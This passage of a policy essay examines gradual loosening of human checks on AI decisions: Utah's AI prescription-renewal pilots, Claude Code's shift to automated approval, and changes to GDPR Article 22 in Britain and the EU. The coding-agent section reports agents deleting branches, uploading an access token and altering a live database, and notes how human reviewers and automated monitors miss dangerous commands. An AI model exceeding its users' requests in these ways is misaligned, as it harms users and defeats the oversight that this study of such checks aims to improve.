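Michelle Mello, a health policy scholar at Stanford, calls this kind of risk "scope creep". Once an organisation has accepted an AI tool, the vendor may change it substantially with less scrutiny than it received at the start. She compared the pilot to the camel's nose in the tent, the image Rizzo and Whitman used for slippery slopes. The state lists her among its healthcare AI advisers, so her criticism is at least reaching the people in charge.

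### The medical board asks for a suspension

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the programme immediately, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. The Board had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It argued that every renewal requires a clinical decision, because a patient who keeps refilling a drug without assessment may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years. It also accused the state of letting financial motives override patient safety.

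The state refused the next day. Officials wrote in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a physician was still approving every renewal, so the pilot already met the normal standard of care. They said that several medical professionals had vetted the plan before launch and that the state had adopted many of their suggestions. They denied any financial interest in the outcome. They reminded the Board that its role was advisory, and suggested that writing the letter outside a public meeting had bypassed the state's open meetings law.

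The first reason was a good argument against an emergency suspension, because in April a physician could still catch a bad renewal. But it did not address the Board's main objection, which applies most strongly to phases two and three. If every renewal needs a physician's judgement beforehand, good results in phase one cannot justify removing that judgement, so the state has to show which renewals, if any, do not need it.

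In May the consumer organisation Public Citizen (2026) backed the Board's call for a suspension. In June the American College of Physicians (2026) expressed concern about the pilot and urged the Board to press for strong safeguards.

The criticism had some effect. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated 6 May, proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, from the list of drugs the system can renew. It also proposed that the system screen patients for signs of bleeding before each renewal of certain blood-thinning drugs, with a physician visit at about day 90. Finally, it proposed deleting the clause in Doctronic's terms of service that said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". The Office has since taken flecainide and the headache drug butalbital off the list.

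The memorandum also casts doubt on the original drug list. The Office wrote that the list excluded drugs that require routine laboratory monitoring, but then proposed requiring laboratory results for the blood thinners and for the blood pressure drug chlorthalidone. Either the first statement was wrong or the Office had changed its mind about which drugs need monitoring, and the outside criticism was useful either way.

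The Office was more lenient about medical records. Doctronic can see which drugs a patient has received, but not necessarily recent test results or a hospital's notes. The Office accepted that such records matter most in chronic disease, the pilot's main subject, but it still rejected a rule requiring either the patient's record or a free video visit. Instead, it recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to choose one of the two and note why any decline.

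The regulator argued that, by one estimate, 22.1% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and that a strict rule might exclude people who would benefit most. It also argued that pharmacists and telehealth companies already renew some prescriptions with limited information, so the rule would hold the AI system to a higher standard. This appeal to equal treatment is one of Volokh's mechanisms, and the regulator made it explicitly at the time. The access argument is reasonable, but the equal-treatment argument has the same weakness as Victoria's appeal to its neighbours.

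The Board did not get the suspension it wanted, but it now has a regular part in the process. It set up an AI working group that meets with the Office, comments on proposals and suggests experts. According to the Utah Medical Board's minutes, one member, Jim Sutton, complained that the discussion had begun with "how do we do this" instead of "should we do this". The Office has also asked the Board to help evaluate about 40 new proposals. That could give physicians more influence over each pilot but make it harder for them to object to the programme as a whole.

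### First prescriptions and more companies

The state signed a separate agreement with Legion Health, whose system renews psychiatric drugs. Doctronic's list already included common antidepressants, so this is less of a move into riskier territory than it may seem. Legion's permission is also narrower. The Utah Department of Commerce says that the permission excludes benzodiazepines and antipsychotics, and that the system must refer a patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania or pregnancy. Legion must also meet numerical thresholds, with physicians agreeing with its system in more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. Doctronic's early results of 91% and 97% would fall below the first threshold if the state measured agreement in the same way.

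In October 2026 the state announced three more pilots. August AI will renew routine prescriptions, and Expect Fitness will design exercise and care plans for pelvic floor therapy. Neither had begun by 8 October, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). The third pilot, run by Nolla Health, goes further than the refill pilots because its system assesses a patient's acne and issues a first prescription. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* that all three could eventually operate without human review.

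Nolla's system uses facial images and the patient's answers to choose from preapproved treatments. It may prescribe only low-risk creams and other topical treatments. It must block or refer patients who are under 18, are pregnant or breastfeeding, or have severe acne. A physician approves each prescription in advance for the first 100 patients only.

| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
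|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Renewals of about 190 drugs | Renewals of psychiatric drugs | First prescriptions and refills for acne |
| Physician approves each case in advance | First 250 patients; now 250 prescriptions per medication group | First 250 requests | First 100 patients |
| Physician reviews each case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | 500 patients, reviewed daily |
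| Later review | 5–10% of renewals, monthly | Random sample, monthly | Sample, weekly |
| Agreement rate needed to advance | No number in the signed agreement | Above 98%, then above 99% | See below |

The Office describes stricter stages for pilots of this kind. Two independent physicians must approve every prescription in the first stage. A company can apply to move on only after at least 95% agreement and no missed safety exclusions "across hundreds of cases". This requirement is hard to reconcile with a first stage of 100 patients. The Office may be describing a general standard that Nolla's terms depart from, or ASCO AI in Oncology may have simplified those terms.

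Nolla's pilot is the newest and runs until October 2027. Doctronic's pilot was still in phase one when the state published its five-month results, and its initial term ended in October 2026. The Office says any continuation requires a new decision.

The state has used more outside evaluators as the programme has grown. It began an independent review of Doctronic's results so that the company's own physicians would not be the only people judging them. Auditing firms and academic health organisations will examine anonymised decision logs and test the systems' safeguards. Evaluators approved by the Office will also vet new proposals before any patient takes part.

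Federal law could impose a further limit. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, points out that Utah can waive its own rules but not federal ones. Gerke asks whether Nolla's system is a medical device and, if so, whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal regulator of drugs and devices, needed to review it before the pilot started. In response to such concerns, the Office says that its agreements apply only to state law, do not interfere with the FDA's authority and complement federal oversight. Gerke's question remains open because this is Utah's position, not the FDA's.

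### Erosion or a staged test

The record so far looks more like a staged test than erosion, because the state has also tightened limits since launch. It raised the threshold for leaving phase one, removed two drugs and proposed tighter rules for several others. Doctronic also did not move to phase two on a fixed date.

The programme has widened faster than any single pilot. In April officials reassured the Board that Doctronic's system could not start new prescriptions. Less than six months later they let another company's system do so. This broke no promise, because the April limit applied only to Doctronic. But officials can leave an earlier limit out of each new agreement, much as Australian legislators left out limits when they copied Victoria's law. The stages control how a company moves from one level of review to the next, but the state can still allow first prescriptions before it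 finishes testing renewals.

This matters less if the new task is safer. An unsuitable acne cream will usually do less harm than a blood thinner that a patient should have stopped taking, so whether a prescription is a renewal or a first one is a poor guide to its risk. The Office says it demands more evidence as the possible harm rises. On that principle, a short first stage may be enough for acne but would not be for a pilot that started patients on heart drugs. In either case, a small number of reviews can miss rare errors.

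The pressure to let AI prescribe more comes mostly from companies. Doctronic's other co-founder, Matt Pavelle, hopes to add injectable drugs for diabetes and weight loss once the company has shown that its system is safe. He has also talked to regulators in Arizona. These ambitions are not evidence of erosion, but they make it important that someone other than the company seeking approval decides what counts as safe.

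The Office says that its pilots move out of close supervision "on evidence, not on schedule". This would be easier to check if we knew the pass mark for each stage before the results came in. If the Office set Doctronic's mark at 90% after seeing a score of 91%, meeting it would prove nothing. We would have stronger evidence that the stages work if the Office held some pilots back, or restored full review after a serious error as its rules require. If every pilot advances as soon as it reaches the required number of patients, the reviews are probably a formality.

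The agreement rate also needs an independent check, because physicians who nearly always approve a system's recommendations may stop reading them closely. Outside physicians could judge a random sample of the same cases without seeing what the system recommended. Data comparing patients' later outcomes with those of similar patients who renewed prescriptions the usual way would be even better. Such checks can do more good here than in Dutch euthanasia reviews, because a physician who finds a bad renewal can often still stop the treatment.

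When an agreement reaches its three-year maximum, the old rule will apply again unless legislators or the licensing agency make a more permanent change. The Office must report its findings to a legislative committee every November, so there should be a public record of the evidence they had when they decided.

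## Approving the actions of coding agents: a human check that stopped working

There is far more data on how carefully people review the decisions of coding agents than on how carefully Utah's physicians review an AI system's decisions about patients' medicines. People who use coding agents review decisions about their own work, often dozens of times a day. A coding agent is an AI system that writes software, edits files and runs commands, which may install programs, delete data or send it elsewhere. Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, originally asked a person for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. In August 2026, Anthropic began to replace that person, by default, with an automated check.

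### What the prompts were for

Agents sometimes do more than their users want. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) lists incidents from the company's log. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches, which are separate lines of work on a shared project. A second uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to restructure a live database. A user who sees such a command before it runs can refuse it.

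Users receive too many approval requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports of agents damaging users' files, describes sessions with hundreds of approval prompts. Weak review by the user contributed to the damage in 105 of the reports. In 80 of these, the user had turned on a setting that approves everything, and in 31 the prompt contained too little information. Some reports involved both problems. Prompts usually show the command but not its effect, so a request to run a script looks routine even though approving it allows everything in the script.

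People who repeatedly see the same kind of request stop reading it and click yes, which is known as approval fatigue. The problem is older than AI agents. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites research showing that few people read or understand the permission screens shown when they install software, and that people accept consent notices that look familiar. An agent's request can be harder to judge, because a step that is harmless by itself may complete a harmful series.

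### How users gave up checking

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) compares new and experienced users of Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions ran it with full automatic approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the share had passed 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the work the agent does between an instruction and its next stop.

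Anthropic concludes that experienced users have changed how they supervise, letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. The Decoder, however, wrote of the same figures that these users "don't intervene much more often". Experienced users still let about 91 turns in 100 run without interruption. They interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or a correction, which may have more to do with finishing the task than with safety. An interruption also comes after the agent has started, which is too late to stop a command that deletes a folder in a second. People who distrust the tool probably seldom reach 750 sessions, so part of the rise in automatic approval may reflect which users stayed.

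In March 2026 Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of permission prompts. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reported 97% by August. If the two figures are comparable, the refusal rate fell by more than half, from 7% to 3%.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, since most commands are harmless and a better agent proposes fewer bad ones. A comparison with plans is more informative. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Some who reject a plan presumably just want the task done differently, but they must at least have read it.

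Users also granted permissions that lasted beyond a single request. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt. Anthropic counts 5% who allowed every command and another 43% whose rules were nearly as broad, because they let the agent run any program in a common language such as Python. The share of users with a rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off altogether.

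*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that "always allow" choices relieve fatigue but silently widen what the user trusts. A user who only wants to stop one annoying prompt can give the agent wider authority without deciding to. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They advise toolmakers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, since the user may just be tired.

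The pressure grows with the number of agents. In August 2026, agents at Anthropic worked six hours for every hour worked by employees. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that 80% of delays in Claude sessions come from agents waiting for a person.

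### Automated approval becomes the default

In March, Anthropic introduced an optional "auto mode", in which an automated check reviews the agent's actions and the user no longer sees most approval requests. On 14 August, Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans, except for users who had already set a different default (Hall 2026, *PSA*). From late October, the company extended automated approval to most Claude apps on those plans. Newer versions of Claude Code now start in auto mode in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code on every plan, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, which still suggests manual approval for sensitive work and unfamiliar code.

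Some limits became tighter at the same time. Auto mode suspends the broad standing rules that let the agent run anything. Anthropic also designed it never to approve certain actions, such as sending a user's secrets to an outside destination. To take one of these actions, a user has to leave the mode or run the command personally. Anthropic therefore removed a procedural safeguard, human approval, but added an eligibility limit.

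Other companies have described the same problem. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak write that people stop reading carefully after enough prompts, and give this as a reason for automated review in the coding tool Cursor. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Perplexity, an AI search company, regards approval fatigue as a core vulnerability, and describes per-action oversight as "already showing strain".

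### Testing people against the automated check

Anthropic's main evidence for the change is an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers hired through a research vendor. The testers did coding work in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. No dangerous command ran, even if the tester approved it. The automated check then judged the same commands.

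Testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the automated check blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports how often their decisions differed, and the remaining counts can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Automated check blocked | Automated check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

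The small number in the top row matters most to anyone who wants to keep both safeguards. If the testers had reviewed every command alongside the automated check, the two together would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937.

People also blocked a smaller share of dangerous commands as sessions went on, falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's rate stayed flat. This is the most direct measurement of approval fatigue in coding agents so far, but Anthropic does not report whether it chose the moment of the dangerous prompt at random. If it did not, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been quick to approve from the start.

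Fatigue also explains less of the failure than the headline suggests, because testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session, before they had time to tire. The prompts may have been hard to read, or the testers may already have had a habit of clicking yes.

The study has other limits. Anthropic sells the product and designed the comparison. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose if a folder was deleted, and they knew less about which commands to expect. A developer with a year of work at stake might well do better. On the other hand, people usually take more care when they know someone is evaluating them.

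The experiment also tested only dangerous commands, so a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic's earlier tests partly fill this gap. In March, the automated check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by employees' agents. It also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, a small sample but more realistic than invented commands.

Anthropic also had an AI model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only data that users had agreed to share. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting records from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This supports the experiment's result only weakly, because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because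 the rates apply only to flagged sessions.

An independent study gives a better picture of human reviewers. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages. People who had to review every action themselves blocked 59.6% of these seven. For another group, an AI model approved some actions and referred the rest to the user. It referred all seven excessive actions, but users blocked 53.9% of them.

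A third group wrote its own standing rules and did worst, blocking about 40%. Most of these participants chose "ask me" for most kinds of action and then said yes when asked.

Human approval is therefore not always as weak as the 13.6% result. Yan's participants saw at most 18 prompts, written in plain language, over a few minutes. The coding testers often saw many more prompts, and theirs were for technical commands. But some of the actions classed as excessive in Yan's study were mild enough for a reasonable person to welcome, so the two percentages don't measure quite the same thing.

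### Why overseeing an agent wears people down

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the job itself causes this decline. They trace the idea to *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper by Lisanne Bainbridge. As a machine takes over more of a task, its human operator gets less practice and loses track of what is going on. The operator still has to step in when the machine fails, which is when practice and awareness matter most.

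Mitchell and colleagues apply this to AI agents. A user is trying to get work done and is also supposed to supervise the agent doing it. The agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can follow, so the user falls back on shortcuts, such as trusting a fluent explanation or assuming that the agent will do what its plan describes. They also write that "oversight degrades the overseer": over time, someone who no longer writes the code has fewer occasions to think hard about it, and gradually loses the skill needed to spot a mistake.

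They also describe a possible feedback loop. Companies often train and evaluate AI systems partly on whether users approve of the results. If a tired user's quick approval counts as a success, training may favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, which make the next quick approval more likely.

Some parts of this argument have stronger evidence than others. Anthropic's experiment supports the claim about attention within a single session. The claim about long-term loss of skill rests mostly on research into other kinds of work and on developers' own accounts, and the feedback loop is a hypothesis. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to assess, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions as they happen. This distinction is fair and makes search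 engines a poor guide to how people will respond to agents, but it does not show that people cannot adapt.

Having people approve larger choices instead of single commands may not restore the check, although the 39% rejection rate for plans suggests that they pay attention to such choices. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 professional analysts study a dataset with a coding agent and make a policy recommendation. At each of four decisions about the analysis, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When later asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent.

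Both options were defensible, so the analysts were not wrong to follow the agent. But their judgement was much less independent than it appeared from their explanations. A person who reviews only the big decisions may also approve those by habit.

### Did the decay justify the new default?

An opponent of delegation can argue that this history has most of the features of a slippery slope. Claude Code began with a person approving the agent's actions. Anthropic chose a design that produced many prompts, users stopped reading them, and the company then cited their inattention as a reason to let the agent act without their approval. Volokh described a similar mechanism, in which people stop applying a distinction that takes too much effort. The company also had a commercial motive, since it reports that business users of auto mode complete about 25% more code changes.

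Anthropic changed its standard of comparison between March and August. In March it wrote that the automated check was "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully approved every action by hand. In August it compared the check with an average user clicking through prompts, who catches 13.6% of dangerous commands and is therefore easy to outperform.

The case for the change is that a default should suit the people who will use it. Careful reviewers can still choose manual approval. Many others had already switched the prompts off or written rules to avoid them, and an automated check makes these users safer. Bringing back the prompts would mostly restore a check that people don't carry out. In February Anthropic argued on similar grounds that governments should not require human approval of every action, and should focus on whether people can monitor an agent and intervene. Anthropic has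 an interest in this position, but the evidence supports its objection to requiring approval of every action. There is much less evidence that people who watch an agent work would notice a dangerous command in time.

The erosion therefore happened before August, when users were still getting prompts but most had stopped using them to decide anything. The new default widened what the agent could do without approval, and Anthropic published more evidence for that change than Victoria's government offered for loosening its assisted dying law. The company did not test how well people review requests when they get only a few clear ones a day. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) uses a model of a reviewer who tires to argue that an agent that asks five times a day can be safer than one that asks 500 times. The paper did not test this on people, and Yan's participants did no better with ten prompts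 than with 18. But they saw those ten prompts within a few minutes, so the result may not apply to someone who gets five in a day.

Anthropic still advises users to review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems. If Bainbridge was right, users will be poorly prepared to do this, because the default setting no longer gives them any practice on ordinary work.

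## European and British law on fully automated decisions

Anthropic could decide for itself whether people had to approve a coding agent's actions, but the law limits when a European bank can let software refuse loans on its own. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. Britain kept this rule when it left the EU but replaced it in February 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed loosening the EU version, but the original was still in force in December 2026.

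### From the French law of 1978 to Article 22

A 1978 French data protection law barred courts from basing any judgement of a person's behaviour on an automated profile, and barred public bodies and companies from relying on such a profile alone. The EU's 1995 data protection directive extended a similar rule to every member state, covering software that evaluated traits such as a person's creditworthiness, conduct or performance at work.

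The GDPR replaced the directive in 2018. It allows a solely automated decision only if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, the law authorises it, or the person has given explicit consent. The consent exception was new, so the GDPR permitted more than the directive had. But it also gave people the right, under the contract and consent exceptions, to demand that a human intervene and to contest the decision. It sets stricter conditions for sensitive data, such as information about health, religion or ethnic origin.

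Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* notes that the word "solely" had long worried lawyers, because a small amount of human involvement might be enough to take a decision outside the rule.

### The Court of Justice reads the rule broadly

The EU's Court of Justice first interpreted Article 22 in December 2023, in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case after the German credit reference agency involved. A bank had refused a woman a loan because of her SCHUFA score, according to TLT's *SCHUFA case*, and she wanted to know how the agency had calculated it. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision.

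If the court had accepted this, the woman would have had little protection from either company. The bank could not explain the score because SCHUFA had calculated it, and SCHUFA could say that it had not made any decision. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It also held that Article 22 is a ban that applies even if nobody invokes it, as Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains. A company must therefore make sure that it fits one of the exceptions before it uses the software.

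"Draws strongly" is vague, and Rizzo and Whitman would expect disputes about how far it extends. But vague wording can also help tighten a limit, as it did here when the court used the uncertainty about what counts as a "decision" to bring more companies under the ban.

In February 2025 the court strengthened the right to an explanation in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court ruled that the customer was entitled to a clear account of how the system had used their data to reach the result. A mathematical formula would not be enough, but explaining how different data would have changed the outcome might help. A company that wants to protect trade secrets must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

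### Britain replaces the ban

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Britain's version of Article 22 with four new articles, which came fully into force on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, sums up the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". The table compares the two versions, with the old wording taken from Fieldfisher's *Article 22*.

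| | Old Article 22 | New Articles 22A–22D |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point for serious decisions | People have "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" | A solely automated decision is allowed, but the organisation "must ensure that safeguards" are in place |
| Meaning of "solely" | Not defined | "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision" |
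| Conditions for ordinary data | Necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or explicit consent | No special condition, but the organisation may not rely on the new legal ground of "recognised legitimate interests" |
| Conditions for sensitive data | One of the three exceptions, plus explicit consent or a substantial public interest | Explicit consent, or a substantial public interest where a contract or the law also requires or allows the decision |
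| Safeguards | Human intervention, and a chance to give one's view and contest the decision | The same, plus information about the decision |

Suppose a woman in Leeds applies online for a £5,000 loan. The bank's software gives her a score of 540, below the cut-off of 600, and refuses the loan within seconds without any employee seeing her application.

Under the old rule, the bank needed an exception. It could ask for the woman's explicit consent on the application form, or argue that the automated decision was necessary for entering into a contract. That argument was uncertain, because an employee could have assessed the same application. If the bank qualified for either exception, she could ask for a person to look at the case.

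Under the new rule, the bank needs no exception as long as the software uses no sensitive data. The bank must tell her about the decision, let her respond and contest it, and provide human intervention if she asks. If she does nothing, no person has to look at her application. If the software uses health data, such as her payments to a clinic, the bank has to meet the stricter conditions.

The two laws may therefore lead to the same result for this applicant, who had to request a human review under the old rule too. The change matters more where none of the old exceptions clearly applied. For example, an employer with 200 applicants for a job no longer has to show that it needs software to reject them. It would have struggled to show this under the old rule, since a person could read 200 applications in a few days.

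### Who has to act after a refusal

The British government argued that the Act would simplify the rules and encourage innovation while keeping data protection standards high, and the Information Commissioner, who enforces the rules, broadly supported it (Solicitors Journal). Businesses had lobbied to change the rules on automated decisions, but Chambers remarks that they often did so without realising that such decisions were already legal and needed human oversight only in some circumstances. If so, clearer guidance might have solved part of the problem without a new law.

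The old rule took effort to apply because a company had to work out whether each use of software qualified for an exception. Removing that task fits the mechanism Volokh describes, in which people give up a distinction that is hard to administer.

The legal charity Public Law Project objected in its *written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill Public Bill Committee* that the bill would remove the existing right not to be subject to fully automated decisions, except where a decision uses sensitive data. Companies previously had to justify making a decision without human involvement, but now the person affected has to notice a possible mistake and ask someone to correct it. People who are short of time, or who do not know why they were refused, are less likely to do so.

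The government kept the right to human intervention, but that right used to back up a ban and is now the main protection for most decisions. Parliament made this change openly and for stated reasons, so it is easier to describe as widening than as erosion. Whether the right protects people well enough depends on how many ask for a review and how often the review changes the result. The new articles do not require companies to publish either figure, and without them it will be hard to tell whether the safeguards work.

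### When a signature counts as human involvement

A company can also try to avoid the rules by adding a person to the process. For example, the bank in Leeds could have an employee click "confirm" on 1,000 refusals in an eight-hour day, seeing only the score and spending less than 30 seconds on each case. The bank could then claim that its decisions are no longer solely automated. If accepted, this claim would have freed the bank from needing an exception under the old rule, and would free it from the duty to provide the safeguards under the new one.

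A company cannot avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by fabricating human involvement, according to guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities finalised in 2018. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. The British regulator's guidance on AI adds that if reviewers routinely agree with a system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output, their decisions may count as solely automated. In 2023 a Dutch appeal court took a similar view, finding that the human review Uber carried out before shutting out several drivers was hardly more than symbolic.

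The British Act tightened the law by putting "meaningful human involvement" into the definition of a fully automated decision. Anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must also consider how far the decision rests on profiling, which means using personal data to predict or evaluate things about someone. The employee who clicks "confirm" 1,000 times a day would probably not count as meaningfully involved.

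However, the Act lets ministers specify cases that do or do not count as meaningful involvement, if both Houses of Parliament approve. They could use this power to rule out rubber-stamping or to accept a very light check. Parliament would not have to pass another Act, so a future loosening could attract much less attention than the 2025 change.

Parliament set different standards for the police and the intelligence services. The police may withhold the usual safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, but then they must reconsider the decision as soon as they reasonably can, with meaningful human involvement. This is stricter than the rule for banks in one respect, because the person affected does not have to ask for this. For the intelligence services, a decision is not "entirely automated" if a person had an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it, so a decision could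 fall outside the rule even if the official never used that opportunity.

Outsiders would find even a clear definition hard to enforce, because the record shows the reviewer's name and decision but not how much thought went into it. Reviewers may also develop approval fatigue, as users of coding agents did, while the written procedure stays the same. The British regulator began consulting on updated guidance on 31 March 2026.

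### The Commission's proposal and the Council's reply

The Commission's November 2025 proposal, part of the Digital Omnibus package, would have rewritten Article 22 as a list of cases in which automated decisions are allowed. It would also have widened the contract exception to cover decisions that a person could have made instead. A bank, for example, could then have used the exception without showing that its staff were unable to assess the application.

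The Commission presented the package as a way to cut costs and make the law clearer without weakening protection. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal moved Article 22 away from a ban with limited exceptions, and that changing the necessity test would weaken one of the GDPR's strongest safeguards. The Austrian Chamber of Labour saw no apparent need for the GDPR changes (AK Europa, *Digital Omnibus Package*, 2026). Turki (*Digitaler Omnibus*, 2026) reports that the Commission had not carried out a full impact assessment, and that a study by the European Trade Union Institute found that the package would weaken workers' data rights.

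The missing assessment seriously weakens the Commission's case, because it is difficult to argue that a change preserves protection without first examining how people use the existing protection.

Member states dropped the proposal's change to Article 22 from their first draft, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. The Council of the EU's April note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), then offered a compromise that kept the ban and its limited exceptions but put the Commission's looser reading of the contract exception into a recital, an introductory passage that guides how courts interpret a law. The June draft, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), kept this recital and added that a company choosing between equally effective automated methods should use the least intrusive one.

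The recital could matter a great deal because most consumer lending involves a contract. If courts follow it, a lender could find it much easier to automate refusals, even though the ban still appears in Article 22. But a recital cannot override an article, and in SCHUFA the Court of Justice was willing to read Article 22 in favour of the person affected.

The Council, which represents member states, agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*). The Irish minister Thomas Byrne said the package would reduce compliance costs and boost competitiveness (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). The European Parliament has not yet agreed its position and has more than 1,000 amendments to consider (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for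 Digital Omnibus talks*). Rudl expects Parliament's position in February 2027. The two institutions must then negotiate a final text, so for now companies in the EU still have to follow the original Article 22.

### Human oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act addresses whether the person supervising a system is able to do the job, which Article 22 leaves largely open. It classes some uses of AI as high-risk, including most systems that assess people's creditworthiness. A company that builds such a system must design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The design must also help them stay aware of the tendency to trust a machine too much. A bank that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

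These requirements are more specific than anything in Article 22, but they do not set a minimum share of errors that a reviewer must catch. A bank's reviewers could be well trained and still approve almost everything.

The AI Act's high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them by up to 16 months (CADE's *EU Council agrees position to simplify implementation of AI rules*), saying that companies still lacked the technical standards they needed to comply. The Council gave final approval to changes to the Act in June 2026 (EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026)), and the new dates took effect in July (KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026)).

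Canada gave a similar reason for postponing the extension of assisted dying to people with mental illness, saying that the health system was not ready. But Canada's delay kept an existing limit in place, while the EU postponed a new safeguard. Until that safeguard takes effect, banks can keep using credit-scoring software without meeting the AI Act's standard for human oversight.

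## Military weapons: rules on human judgement over the use of force

The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems that are only for military use. In the United States, the main rule on weapons that choose their own targets is a Pentagon policy, Directive 3000.09. It has never required a person to approve every strike, though people often assume it does. Its central phrase has stayed the same since 2012, while military use of AI has grown greatly. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the directive.

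### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Under the current definition, quoted in DefenseScoop (2023), an autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. DefenseScoop (2023) gives the example of homing missiles that need no guidance after launch.

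A person can exercise judgement over the use of force well before the strike. Suppose a commander sends 20 drones to destroy missile launchers in a ten-kilometre square over the course of an hour. The commander has chosen the place, the time and the type of target. The Pentagon could call that an appropriate level of human judgement even though nobody sees each launcher before a drone hits it.

Apart from testing, the main procedural safeguard is review by top officials, who must approve certain weapons before formal development and again before the military fields them. The table simplifies the rules in the 2023 version of the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*.

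| Type of weapon | What selects the target | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | An operator | Generally not required |
| Autonomous, with an operator who can override it | The weapon | Required, except for some defensive uses against equipment, such as shooting down missiles aimed at a ship |
| Autonomous, without such an operator | The weapon | Required, except for some non-lethal uses against equipment |

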